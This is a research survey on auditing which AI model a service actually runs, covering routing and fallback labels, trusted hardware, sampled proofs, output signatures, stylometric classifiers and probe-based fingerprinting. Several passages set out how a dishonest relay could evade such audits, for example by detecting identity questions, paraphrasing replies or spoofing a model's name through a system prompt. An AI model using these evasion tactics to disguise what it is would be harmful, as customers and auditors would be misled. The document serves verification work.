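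Open-weight models allow a cleaner test because a researcher can save the raw reasoning, have a second model summarize it, and give some readers the original and others the summary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this with human readers in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They used GPT-4o-mini to summarize DeepSeek R1's reasoning on hard science and mathematics questions from an Indian university entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who knew the basics but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and each version of the test had 25 participants. Because half the answers were wrong, the last column below can be calculated from the other two.

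| What participants saw besides the answer | Judgments that were right | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | 60.4% | 76.0% | 45% |
| Summary | 56.2% | 64.6% | 48% |
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 47% |

Readers of the raw reasoning did best overall, but only because they accepted more answers, including more wrong ones. Neither the raw reasoning nor the summary helped readers much in spotting errors. The overall gap of 4.2 points between the two could easily be due to chance, because with about 200 judgments per group, the standard error of the difference is roughly 5 points even if every judgment is independent.

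A capable monitor might get more out of the raw reasoning than these participants did. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues that tested how useful summaries and raw reasoning were for predicting whether an answer was correct. Their usefulness varied substantially with how capable the reader was and whether the reader could see the original prompt.

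## Can the assistant's statement, the provider's label or a technical proof be trusted?

Asking a model to identify itself is the simplest check, but its answer is weak evidence because a language model cannot inspect its own weights. It can draw only on what it learned about itself in training and the text the service gives it.

### Asking the model

Cai and colleagues asked open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families to identify themselves. They put each question 500 times to the original version of each model and to an 8-bit copy, then searched the replies for the names of the family and the developer. The replies gave no more detail than those names. Gemma, for example, gave its family name and "Google DeepMind", but not its size. When the researchers asked directly about size or precision, the models were right less than 5% of the time and often refused to answer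 or made up a figure.

A self-report that gives only the model family cannot distinguish a large Llama from a small one, or a full-precision copy from a quantized one. This makes it tempting for a dishonest seller to substitute the cheaper version.

Even the family name is easy to fake. Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen a system prompt saying that they were LLaMA, made by Meta AI, and their answers about their identity became much less accurate. Occasionally a model contradicted the prompt, for instance by saying that Mistral AI had trained it, not Meta. Such an answer is better evidence than an ordinary one because it goes against the model's instructions. But a seller can also detect the question "What model are you?" and send it to a genuine copy of the named model, while a cheaper model handles everything else.

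Even so, ChatGPT may be able to name the active model when asked, as OpenAI said it would in the statement that Willison quoted. Each time the router picks a model, the service could write that model's name into the system prompt for the model to repeat. The answer would then be as reliable as the software that fills in the name. If the service instead gave every model the same name, the answer would be equally likely from any of them and would not help identify which one responded.

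Even a truthful answer to "which model are you?" may not identify the model that wrote an earlier reply, because the router also selects which model answers that question. Suppose a user writes about a bereavement, gets a reply from the model for sensitive topics, and then asks which model is active. The new question isn't emotional, so the router may send it to the default model, which could correctly give its own name. The user would then wrongly believe that the default model wrote the earlier reply.

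### Claude's record of a fallback

A provider's label comes from the software around the model, so it doesn't depend on the model identifying itself correctly. The most detailed public example is the record that Anthropic's API returns when a safety classifier stops one Claude model and another Claude model takes over.

The record has three relevant parts. The main "model" field identifies the model that produced the returned message. A fallback block marks where one model's output ends and another's begins. It also identifies the model that declined, the model that continued and, in most cases, the policy area that triggered the classifier. The "usage.iterations" list has an entry for every attempt, with the number of tokens the model read and wrote. In Anthropic's example, the entry for Fable 5 shows no output tokens and the entry for Opus 4.8 shows 264, so Opus wrote the whole answer.

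The three parts can disagree, depending on how the turn went:

| What happened on the turn | Main model field | Fallback block | Entries in usage.iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answered | Fable | None | No fallback entry |
| Fable declined at once and Opus answered | Opus | At the start of the reply | Fable, then Opus as fallback |
| Fable stopped partway through a streamed reply and Opus finished it | Fable, when the stream opens | Where Opus takes over | Fable, then Opus as fallback |
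| A sticky turn went straight to Opus | Opus | None | Opus as fallback only |

In the third case, the API sends the model's name before the classifier stops Fable's output. A program that reads the name only at the start of the stream will attribute the reply to Fable, even though Opus finished it.

For about an hour after a fallback, the API keeps a record of which model took over the conversation. A sticky turn, which goes straight to that model, has no fallback block because no model declined it. Anthropic describes this record as best-effort, so the API may try Fable again at any time, and an auditor cannot safely assume that every turn after the first fallback came from Opus.

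Suppose a conversation has ten turns within an hour. The classifier stops Fable before it answers the third, so Opus answers instead, and the remaining seven go straight to Opus. A log of the requested model shows Fable ten times, and a count of fallback blocks shows one Opus turn. Only the usage record shows the correct number of Opus turns, eight. Bricken and colleagues therefore tell developers to build their statistics from the usage record and warn that logs of the requested model are wrong whenever a fallback occurs.

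Whether the program streams the reply can change which model writes it. Opus continues from Fable's partial text only if the reply is streaming. If the program requests the complete reply at once, the API discards Fable's text and Opus starts over. Opus then writes the whole reply, although the usage record still lists the tokens that Fable wrote. Two evaluators who differ only in this setting could therefore be grading different mixtures of the two models' text.

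Some testing software now handles these cases, including Inspect, a model evaluation framework from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, whenever a fallback model replies, including on sticky turns, Inspect records both the requested model and the one that replied. It also counts the fallbacks for each test item. Without a fallback model, a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a failed task, so Inspect can stop and report an error instead.

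### Labels from OpenAI and OpenRouter

OpenAI's API reference defines the "model" field in a response as the model used to generate it. The forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) recounts how a customer used this field to discover an unexpected switch in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model the customer was using, had become slower and felt different, so the customer turned on detailed logging and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field.

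OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains the likely cause. Classifiers were rerouting traffic that looked like risky cybersecurity work to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. The request logs correctly named the model that responded, but the customer had to look there to find it because the on-screen notice had reached only a test version of the command-line tool. Four days after the customer's log entry, Matin (2026), in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning*, changed the tool's code to compare the requested model with the one the server reported and to warn the user if they differed.

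OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the API now returns an error message for flagged requests and does not switch to another model. It also says that an alias for a cybersecurity model can lead to different models depending on a customer's approved access. Two laboratories comparing results obtained under such an alias therefore need the model name in the response as well as the one in the request.

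OpenRouter's Auto Router picks a model for each prompt, and OpenRouter says the model field in the response names the one it used. Programs can get more detail only by asking for it with every request. According to OpenRouter's *Router Metadata*, this includes the model name the customer requested, the provider and model OpenRouter selected, any failed attempts, and any changes to the request. OpenRouter can, for example, compress a long conversation from 42 messages to 30, in which case the selected model still answers, but without receiving everything the user wrote.

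A cache stores a reply and sends it again when the same request comes in. OpenRouter never includes routing details with cached replies, because the details might not match how it produced the stored reply. An auditor who repeats a prompt to sample a model's behaviour should turn caching off, or the repeats may all be copies of one answer.

### What a label cannot show

The model name in a response is just text, and nothing links it to the computation that produced the reply. A relay that sends requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one can still put the expensive model's name in the response, and it could falsify the usage record too. Labels are therefore good evidence of switches that an honest provider chooses to report, but they are nearly worthless for detecting deliberate substitution.

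Even an accurate model name usually doesn't specify the precision of the weights, and it doesn't reveal hidden instructions or interventions like the original safeguard on Fable 5.

OpenAI once offered a label for part of this gap. The "system_fingerprint" (OpenAI, 2023) represents the configuration of the system behind a response, so that developers can notice when the configuration changes. Ristea and Mavroudis saw this label change so often that a new value is little evidence of a change in behaviour.

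### The privacy cost of routing labels

More detailed labels would help auditors but would also make users less private. Routers choose models partly by topic, so a record of which models answered someone can reveal what that person asks about, even if nobody keeps the messages.

Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms in October 2026. At least six can record the model and caller for each request without storing any text, and several do so by default. In an organisation that uses OpenRouter, every member can see the model, cost and timing of all other members' requests.

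Chen then tested whether an observer could use such a record to distinguish people who often asked medical questions from people who never did. For each person, the observer saw the lengths of 20 messages and how the program RouteLLM had routed each one. Given one person of each kind, the observer would correctly pick out the medical asker 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is tentative because it fell short of the 75% target Chen had set in advance and relied on the doubtful medical labels. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the figure was 92%, which Chen considers an upper estimate.

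Keeping one model for a whole conversation barely reduced the leak. A better defence adjusted the router so that each sensitive category reached the strong model as often as other messages of the same length. With accurate topic labels, this removed the gap on real traffic and lowered accuracy on a benchmark by at most 0.2 percentage points. With labels from a lightweight topic classifier, it removed only half the gap.

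Anthropic's fallback block can include the policy area, so no one has to infer it. A company that deletes its employees' messages but keeps these blocks may still have a record of who asked about biology and when.

### Trusted hardware

A technical proof is meant to convince a customer who doesn't trust the seller. One kind uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and the weights, a short string that changes if even one bit of the original does. The hardware then produces a signed statement of the hash, called an attestation, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer compares the hash with the one published for the named model.

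A valid attestation proves that a particular machine has loaded particular weights and software. It can distinguish a quantized copy from the original, because the two have different hashes. It can also cover hidden instructions if the hardware measures them with the rest of the software. Anyone can compute the correct hash for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the developer has to supply the hash, so a match shows that the endpoint runs whatever the developer registered under that name. The customer still has to trust the chip manufacturer.

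The attested machine also has to be the one that answered. A dishonest relay could present a genuine attestation from one machine and send the request to another. To prevent this, the customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the sealed area, or the sealed area has to sign each reply.

The protection slowed the model modestly in tests. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100, with and without the protection. With 64 requests at a time, which is closer to how a busy service works, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.9%. With a single request, it fell by 15.4%. The wait for the first token grew by 9% with one request and 16% with 64, about a hundredth of a second in both cases. Adoption is the greater obstacle, because providers need suitable chips and have to publish enough of their software for outsiders to check the hash.

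### Zero-knowledge proofs and sampled checks

With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer relies on mathematics instead of trusting a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which reveals nothing about them but prevents the provider from later claiming it committed to different ones. For each reply, the provider then proves that running the committed weights on the customer's input gives that output. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

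A technical proof gives the strongest guarantee of how a single reply was computed, but *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as impractical for commercial services. Producing the proofs takes far more computing than the inference itself. Existing proof systems also require whole-number arithmetic, which runs inefficiently on modern AI chips. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimals, and the rounding can differ slightly from run to run, so there is no single exact result to prove.

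IMMACULATE avoids both problems by checking a sample of replies and allowing for rounding. The provider commits to a full-precision version of the model. While answering each request, it records the scores from which it chose each token, about one kilobyte per token, and sends a commitment to them with the reply. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and asks for a proof only after the reply arrives. The provider then reruns the same tokens through the full-precision model and proves how far the recorded scores were from that model's scores.

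The distance between two sets of token probabilities runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For Llama 3 70B at the advertised 16-bit precision, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens. That share rose to 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The auditor flags a reply if the distance is large at too many of its tokens.

Guo and colleagues set the threshold to flag fewer than one honest reply in 100,000. They extrapolated this rate because they tested only thousands of replies and flagged no honest ones. At that threshold, the test caught 1.3% to 10.3% of replies from 8-bit copies, depending on the model and type of question, and 42% to 99% of replies from smaller substitutes.

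Catching 1% is enough if the auditor checks many replies. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those, each audit has a 0.1% chance of success, and the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one catch is

N = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

The same formula gives only 70 for a smaller substitute that is caught 42% of the time. It gives about 30,000 if the provider substitutes an 8-bit copy on 1% of requests.

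Recording the scores reduced an honest provider's output by 0.3% to 1.0%, and each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. At a billion requests a day, 3,000 proofs would take 0.1% to 0.3% as much running time as the day's traffic. But for a small seller with 100,000 requests a day, the same number of proofs would take at least twelve times as long as answering the requests. The method therefore suits large providers much better than small relays, where substitution may be more tempting.

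The IMMACULATE prototype produced its proofs inside a sealed area on an Intel processor, although Guo and colleagues present the system as free of trusted hardware. The prototype doesn't need special graphics chips, but its users still have to trust the processor's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed area, but it would take more computation.

The method also assumes that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, and does so to save money. The experiments used school mathematics and general-knowledge questions. An auditor who sends only such questions would not detect a provider that changes models when a message mentions viruses.

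### Signatures in the output

A model's output can also carry a signature that nobody deliberately added. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes one that comes from the last steps of the model's computation. Nearly all current models scale their final internal state to a standard length, which places it on the surface of a sphere with as many dimensions as the state. A last layer of weights then converts the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse that is different for each model. To check an output, the verifier reverses the last layer and tests whether the result lies on the sphere.

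In tests on four open-weight models, each output was several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipse than to any other model's. The test also separated the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it. It needs the full set of probabilities for only one token, while statistical tests of log probabilities have to combine many tokens.

To forge a closed model's signature, an attacker would have to work out its ellipse from the model's outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the queries would cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's price. The attacker would then have to compute the ellipse from those outputs. The computing time grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling d multiplies the time by 64. By a rough extrapolation, the computation would take thousands of years for a 70-billion-parameter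 model. This isn't a cryptographic guarantee, and someone may yet find a faster method.

The provider needs no extra work to produce the signature, but checking it requires the model's probabilities and its secret ellipse. When the paper appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to such probabilities, and then only for a few models. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers could share their ellipses with a trusted third party. That party would need to be very trustworthy, since anyone who knows the ellipse can also forge outputs. Open-weight models have public ellipses, so anyone can forge their outputs, and the signature doesn't protect against a relay that sells these models.

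A valid signature proves that the named model's last layer produced a given set of probabilities, but not that those probabilities belong to the conversation in question. An attacker could collect genuine outputs and string them together so that the most likely tokens spell out any text. The signature also doesn't cover the earlier layers, so a provider can add a steering vector, or retrain everything except the last layer, without changing the ellipse.

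### Whether a proof covers the router

None of these methods, as published, proves that a router chose the right model. IMMACULATE checks the routing inside a single model that uses a few of its many specialised parts for each token, but its proof does not cover the component that chooses between models.

Some of the methods can still show which model was chosen. If a sealed machine signs every reply, the customer learns which model answered, whatever the router did. An output signature could in principle also locate the token at which Opus took over from Fable, because the signature is present in every token's probabilities. An auditor using IMMACULATE would have to check each reply against the model named on its label. Otherwise, a fallback that the provider had announced would look like cheating.

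To prove that the router followed its published rule, the provider would also have to run the router in a sealed area and publish its hash. The customer would need evidence of the information the router used, such as how much the provider trusted the account or how busy the servers were. Without that, a provider could send the student's question about the virus to a cheaper model, label the reply correctly and prove that the cheaper model wrote it. The student still couldn't tell whether the provider chose that model for safety or to save money.

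## Can the text of a single reply reveal which model wrote it?

The wording of a reply is evidence of which model wrote it, even if nobody can verify the reply's label. Language models differ in phrasing and layout, and a program can learn to recognize these differences. Under good conditions, such a program identifies the right model for more than 95% of single replies. It does much worse when the candidate models are closely related or the replies come from settings it wasn't trained on. If few replies come from a second model, even a very accurate test produces many false alarms.

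### How a classifier learns a model's habits

An auditor sends the same questions to every candidate model and labels each reply with the model that wrote it. A program then turns each reply into a list of numbers. A simple method is to count short runs of characters, such as "ly," or a colon followed by a line break, and give less weight to runs that appear in nearly every reply. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, learns from the labelled replies how strongly each number counts for or against each model.

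For a new reply with the numbers z, a common type of classifier computes the probability that model k wrote it as

P(k | z) = e^(cₖ·z) / Σⱼ e^(cⱼ·z)

where cₖ is the list of coefficients learned for model k, cₖ·z multiplies each number by its coefficient and adds up the results, and the sum at the bottom runs over all the candidates. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the classifier picks a model it knows even if none of them wrote the reply. The auditor should measure its accuracy on new questions. Otherwise it could succeed by remembering how each model answered a particular question.

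*Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) treated each model as an author with its own style. The usual starting point today is *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 11,000 replies each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They adapted an existing language model to read the replies instead of counting characters, trained it on 10,000 replies from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

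Those five models are now old. In the same experiments, shuffling the words of each reply lowered accuracy only slightly, so much of the signal is in which words a model uses. The first token alone was enough for about 50% accuracy, and accuracy levelled off after about 256 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

### Closely related models

A substitute is often a variant of the named model, such as a smaller version or a quantized copy. Sun and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their classifier distinguished between two sizes with 63.1% to 85.5% accuracy, depending on the pair.

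Cai and colleagues summarize these results as about 98% accuracy between model families and about 80% between sizes in one series. They then trained the same kind of classifier to separate four models from their own 8-bit copies, again with 10,000 training replies per version. Every result was within two percentage points of 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. With about 2,000 test replies, chance alone moves a result by about one point.

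*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared single replies from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, using several turns of conversation at once.

| Candidates | Source | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
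| Five chat models from different developers | Sun and colleagues | 97.1% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS with 20 or 120 billion parameters (several turns) | White and colleagues | 95% | 50% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | Sun and colleagues | 59.8% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters | Modarres and colleagues | 61.4% | 50% |
| A model and its 8-bit copy | Cai and colleagues | 48.7–51.7% | 50% |

How closely two models are related only roughly predicts how hard they are to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues also tested models that had been trained to imitate a larger one. They could distinguish an 8-billion-parameter model from the Mistral model it came from 99.6% of the time, but a comparable Llama pair only 74.6% of the time. An auditor who suspects a particular substitute therefore has to test it against the model it may have replaced.

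### New questions and new settings

High accuracy on one collection of replies may not carry over to another. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) trained a character-counting classifier on 5,028 stored replies to 383 questions about brands, such as gift ideas and the reputations of companies. The replies came from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, the same Gemini model with web search, Grok, and Perplexity's sonar-pro. On questions not used in training, the classifier identified the correct source 98.14% of the time. Always guessing the most common source would have been right 31.5% of the time.

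A length limit had cut off most of Gemini's replies to one group of questions in mid-sentence, which a classifier could have used as a clue. So Żatuchin repeated the test on only the first 800 characters of each reply, and accuracy barely changed, at 97.84%. Most of the signal was in the layout, as 24 simple statistics, such as the share of lines that begin with a list marker and the amount of bold text, gave 95.79% accuracy on the shortened replies.

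The layout of a reply depends on the collection method as well as the model. Żatuchin held back 360 replies that a different script had collected with web search on, many of them to questions that asked for sources. A classifier trained on the remaining replies correctly identified all 120 from Perplexity but none of the 120 from Grok. When given the full text, it attributed 90 of the Grok replies to Gemini.

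The classifier may have failed because the settings were new or because the version of Grok was new. It is unclear which, because some of the earlier replies had no record of which Grok version wrote them. Either would be a problem in practice, since an outsider often knows neither the settings nor the exact version behind a service.

Smaller changes also reduced accuracy. When Żatuchin trained the classifier without one group of Valentine's gift questions, its accuracy on that group was between 60% and 77%, compared with 33% for guessing. Its main error was mistaking Grok's replies for GPT-5.2's. The figures for individual groups are rough because each group had only 30 replies. The 98% average is much higher because more than two thirds of the replies in it came from one kind of question, on which the classifier was almost perfect.

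The classifier's confidence was also less reliable on unfamiliar material. On familiar kinds of questions, its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When Żatuchin trained it on one subject and tested it on another, with only GPT-5.2 and Gemini as candidates, the gap was about 10 points.

Modarres and colleagues used a broader set of 799 open-ended prompts and one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their classifier was right 81.41% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Its task was harder than Sun's because there were more candidate models and only about 640 training replies per model.

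Layout and structure alone gave 52.42%, far less than in Żatuchin's study. The two studies used different models and measurements, but the difference fits Żatuchin's warning that layout statistics partly reflect how the replies were collected.

The prompts came in four sets. When the researchers trained on three sets and tested on the fourth, accuracy ranged from 67.88% to 84.19%, with a mean of 75.52%. One of the held-out sets contained five kinds of task, with 40 prompts each:

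| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.31% |
| Creative writing | 87.81% |
| Explanation | 84.69% |
| Combining given sources | 39.38% |
| Rewriting a given text | 35.94% |

A model that rewrites a paragraph has to keep much of its content and often its wording, so the result shows little of the model's own style. The style of a reply may be good evidence of which model wrote it if the student asked for an explanation of how a virus enters cells, but probably not if the student asked the assistant to tidy up an essay.

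A dishonest relay could also disguise a substitute model by having another model paraphrase its replies. In the same study, this lowered identification accuracy from 81.41% to 71.86%. Removing the formatting, capitals and punctuation as well lowered it to 55.87%, but customers would notice that. Paraphrasing every reply also costs money, which reduces the saving from using a cheaper model.

### Naming the author without a list of candidates

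An auditor who doesn't know which models are candidates can ask a strong language model who wrote the text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, using stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers, with 25 prompts for each kind of text. The detector models had no examples, web access or list of candidates.

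Claude Fable 5.2 did best, naming the right developer for 59.9% of the texts and the exact model for 10.7%. It named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35.1% of those from the other eight developers.

The method named the exact model for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. For the 2026 models, it usually named an older model from the same developer. It can therefore distinguish Claude from GPT, but it is of little use for telling whether Fable or a recent Opus wrote a reply.

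The detectors also explained their choices and largely agreed on each developer's style. They associated GPT with hedged claims and a missing comma before the last "and" in a list, Claude with spaces around its dashes, and Gemini with a mix of straight and curly quotation marks. A system prompt that sets a house style could remove several of these clues.

The most awkward errors involved models that write like Claude. The three best detectors, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest this is due to distillation, since Anthropic has accused both companies of training on Claude's outputs. The detectors found the same dry wit in these texts as in Claude's, but far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. A relay that sold Kimi K3 as Claude would probably pass this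 check.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a service reroutes 5% of turns to a second model, and a test flags 98% of the rerouted turns (its power) and 2% of the others (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 turns, the test flags 49 of the 50 from the second model and 19 of the 950 from the first, so only 49 of its 68 flags, or 72%, are correct.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 turns were rerouted. A test that is right 80% of the time on both rerouted and genuine turns would flag 40 rerouted turns and 190 genuine ones, so only 17% of its flags would be right. A rule that never flagged anything would be right more often, on 95% of turns. The test still provides some information, because a flag raises the probability of a reroute from 5% to 17% and a clean result lowers it to 1.3%. But one flag is not enough evidence to accuse a provider.

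The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (power ÷ false-positive rate)

A flag from the 98% test multiplies the odds that another model wrote the reply by 49, while a flag from the 80% test multiplies them by only 4. If 5% of turns are rerouted, the overall odds before a flag are 1 to 19, but they vary with what the user asked. If half of all questions about viruses go to another model, a flag from the 80% test on such a question is right 80% of the time. Knowing the provider's routing rules can therefore help as much as a better classifier.

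Published accuracy figures don't give these error rates directly. A classifier that is right 98% of the time among five models may have a much higher false-positive rate for one of them, as the Grok replies show. The auditor needs both rates for the particular pair of models, measured on the kind of conversation being audited.

### Evidence from several turns

An auditor can combine the evidence from several turns. If the 80% test flags three successive turns, and each flag multiplies the odds by 4, the odds rise from 1:19 to 64:19, a probability of about 77%. Two more flags would raise it to 98%. Each turn without a flag divides the odds by 4, so three flags and two unflagged turns give the same probability as a single flag, about 17%.

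This calculation assumes that one model wrote all the turns, as happens after a sticky fallback. It also assumes that the test's errors are independent, so a false alarm on one turn doesn't make a false alarm on the next more likely.

Turns in one conversation are rarely independent, because each reply follows from the same history. If the user asks for short answers without formatting, every later reply may lack the layout the classifier relies on. The classifier can then make the same mistake on all of them.

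Models also pick up the style of a conversation without being told to, as Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) found in *Do language models accommodate their users?*. They had sixteen open models, all versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, take over one speaker's part in three collections of dialogue: everyday conversations, films and radio interviews. In 44 of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the model's use of small words such as pronouns and articles was closer to the preceding line's than that of a random line from the same collection.

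The models also imitated the earlier lines of the speaker they had replaced. On most measures, a model's first line resembled that speaker's lines more than the other speaker's. If the same happens when Opus takes over from Fable, Opus will copy some of Fable's habits, and a classifier could miss the switch for several replies in a row. If the user later returns to Fable, Fable may pick up some of Opus's habits, causing several false alarms in a row.

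The size of this effect may not generalize. People wrote the earlier lines, the models' own lines were at most 40 tokens long, and models trained to follow instructions, as all commercial assistants are, adapted less than the others.

Even moderate dependence makes a large difference, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. The 80% test normally flags a genuine turn 20% of the time. Suppose this rises to 50% straight after another false alarm, and the chance of catching a rerouted turn rises from 80% to 90% straight after a correct flag. Three flags in a row then multiply the odds by

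(0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 13

instead of 64, and the probability of a reroute is 41% instead of 77%. If all three errors always occurred together, three flags would be worth the same as one.

White and colleagues provide some evidence on how well pooling works in real conversations. Their classifier chose among six models with 98% accuracy after a few turns. They published more detail on a harder task, deciding whether two conversations came from agents with the same system prompt. They measured success as the chance that the method scores a matching pair above a non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The method reached 0.69 with the first turn alone and 0.87 with the first three turns together.

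Later turns helped much less. The researchers split 24-turn conversations into groups of three turns. Groups from the first six turns scored 0.87, while later groups scored 0.77, or 0.81 when combined by majority vote. By a rough calculation, a majority vote over six independent groups each scoring 0.77 would score above 0.9, so the later groups probably shared many of their errors. An auditor should therefore not treat a long conversation as a large sample.

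### Conversations with more than one author

No published study appears to have measured how accurately a classifier attributes each turn in conversations written by several models. The high accuracy figures for single replies and whole conversations all come from tests where one model wrote the whole text, so they may overstate accuracy after a conversation switches models.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which one model wrote the early turns and another wrote the last. It covered every pairing of nine models, using 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. The study measured how the switch changed scores but did not try to identify which model wrote each turn.

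Their results still suggest that the second model follows the first model's example. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5-nano's success rate was 13 percentage points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier turns than when GPT-5-nano had written them itself. Part of the gain may come from Claude's turns, which also counted towards the score, but the researchers think later models often continue a format that an earlier one has established. A classifier that relies on format would have trouble identifying which model wrote those later turns.

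In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether someone had replaced an assistant turn in a conversation. Some did well above chance, but detecting a replaced turn does not identify the model that wrote it. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) applies stylistic classification to models that play fixed roles in a system for political analysis. That setting differs from an ordinary chat in which a second model takes over the same role.

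Other methods search a text for the point where its author changes. *LA-CPD* (2026) scores each sentence for how likely a language model is to have written it, then divides the text where the scores shift. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) takes a similar approach, and both search for switches between a person and a model. The same approach could in principle locate where Opus takes over mid-reply, but two Claude models are probably much harder to tell apart than a person and a model.

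Researchers could fill this gap without access to any company's logs. In conversations like those of Khraishi and colleagues, the model that wrote each reply is known, so a classifier's answers would be easy to check. A useful test would include pairs of models from the same developer and measure accuracy separately for the first reply after a switch and for later replies.

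## How do test questions identify the model behind an API?

An auditor who can send messages to an endpoint can use active fingerprinting. The auditor chooses questions that models answer differently, records a reference endpoint's answers, and then sends the same questions to the suspect endpoint. The suspect fails if its answers differ from the reference's by more than an honest endpoint's answers vary when the questions are repeated. Most of the effort goes into choosing the questions and measuring that variation.

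### Eight questions for 42 models

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) uses eight questions to identify, with over 95% accuracy, which of 42 model versions an application is running. The models tested, such as Phi-3 and Qwen2, are long out of date, but the paper's account of what makes a good test question still holds.

Let d measure how different two answers are. A good question makes d large on average between two models, v and v′, and small between two wrappers, s and s′, around the same model:

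- between models, E[d(answer of v, answer of v′)] should be large
- within a model, E[d(answer of v in s, answer of v in s′)] should be small

A useful test question gets different answers from different models and consistent answers from the same model. Many questions meet only one of these requirements. A request for a poem gets different answers from different models, but also from the same model on two tries. A question about the capital of France gets the same answer from every model.

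Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidate questions and searched for a small set that worked well together. Some were harmful requests, which each model refuses in its own words. Others mixed several languages in one sentence. "Who created you?" was also useful. Models often get their own identity wrong, but a false answer still helps if the model gives it consistently. For example, Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly identified themselves as Phi, so the question distinguished two sizes of the same family.

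A small neural network then learned to recognize each model's answers. Its training data came from simulated applications that combined the models with 60 system prompts and a range of settings. One version of the network picks among the 42 known models. Another turns the answers into a list of numbers and finds the closest stored list, so an auditor can add a new model without retraining the network.

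The eight questions are always the same, which is a serious weakness because a dishonest relay can recognize them and send them to the genuine model. Some also look like attacks. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) ran all eight through two common safety filters in *AdaptPrint*. One filter flagged four as attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the other flagged three as attempts to override its instructions.

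### One-word answers

A relay's operator has less reason to notice the prompt "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. In Bruckner's tests, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

The full set has ten tasks. Models pick a random number from 1 to 10, another from 1 to 100, and a random letter, word, colour, animal and city. They also name a favourite number and a favourite colour, and give the result of a coin flip. Each task comes in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 prompts. The 165 models answered each prompt 30 times at temperature 1, or 15 times if they were expensive. A model's fingerprint is its set of 40 answer distributions.

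Bruckner compares two distributions P and Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each is from their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)]

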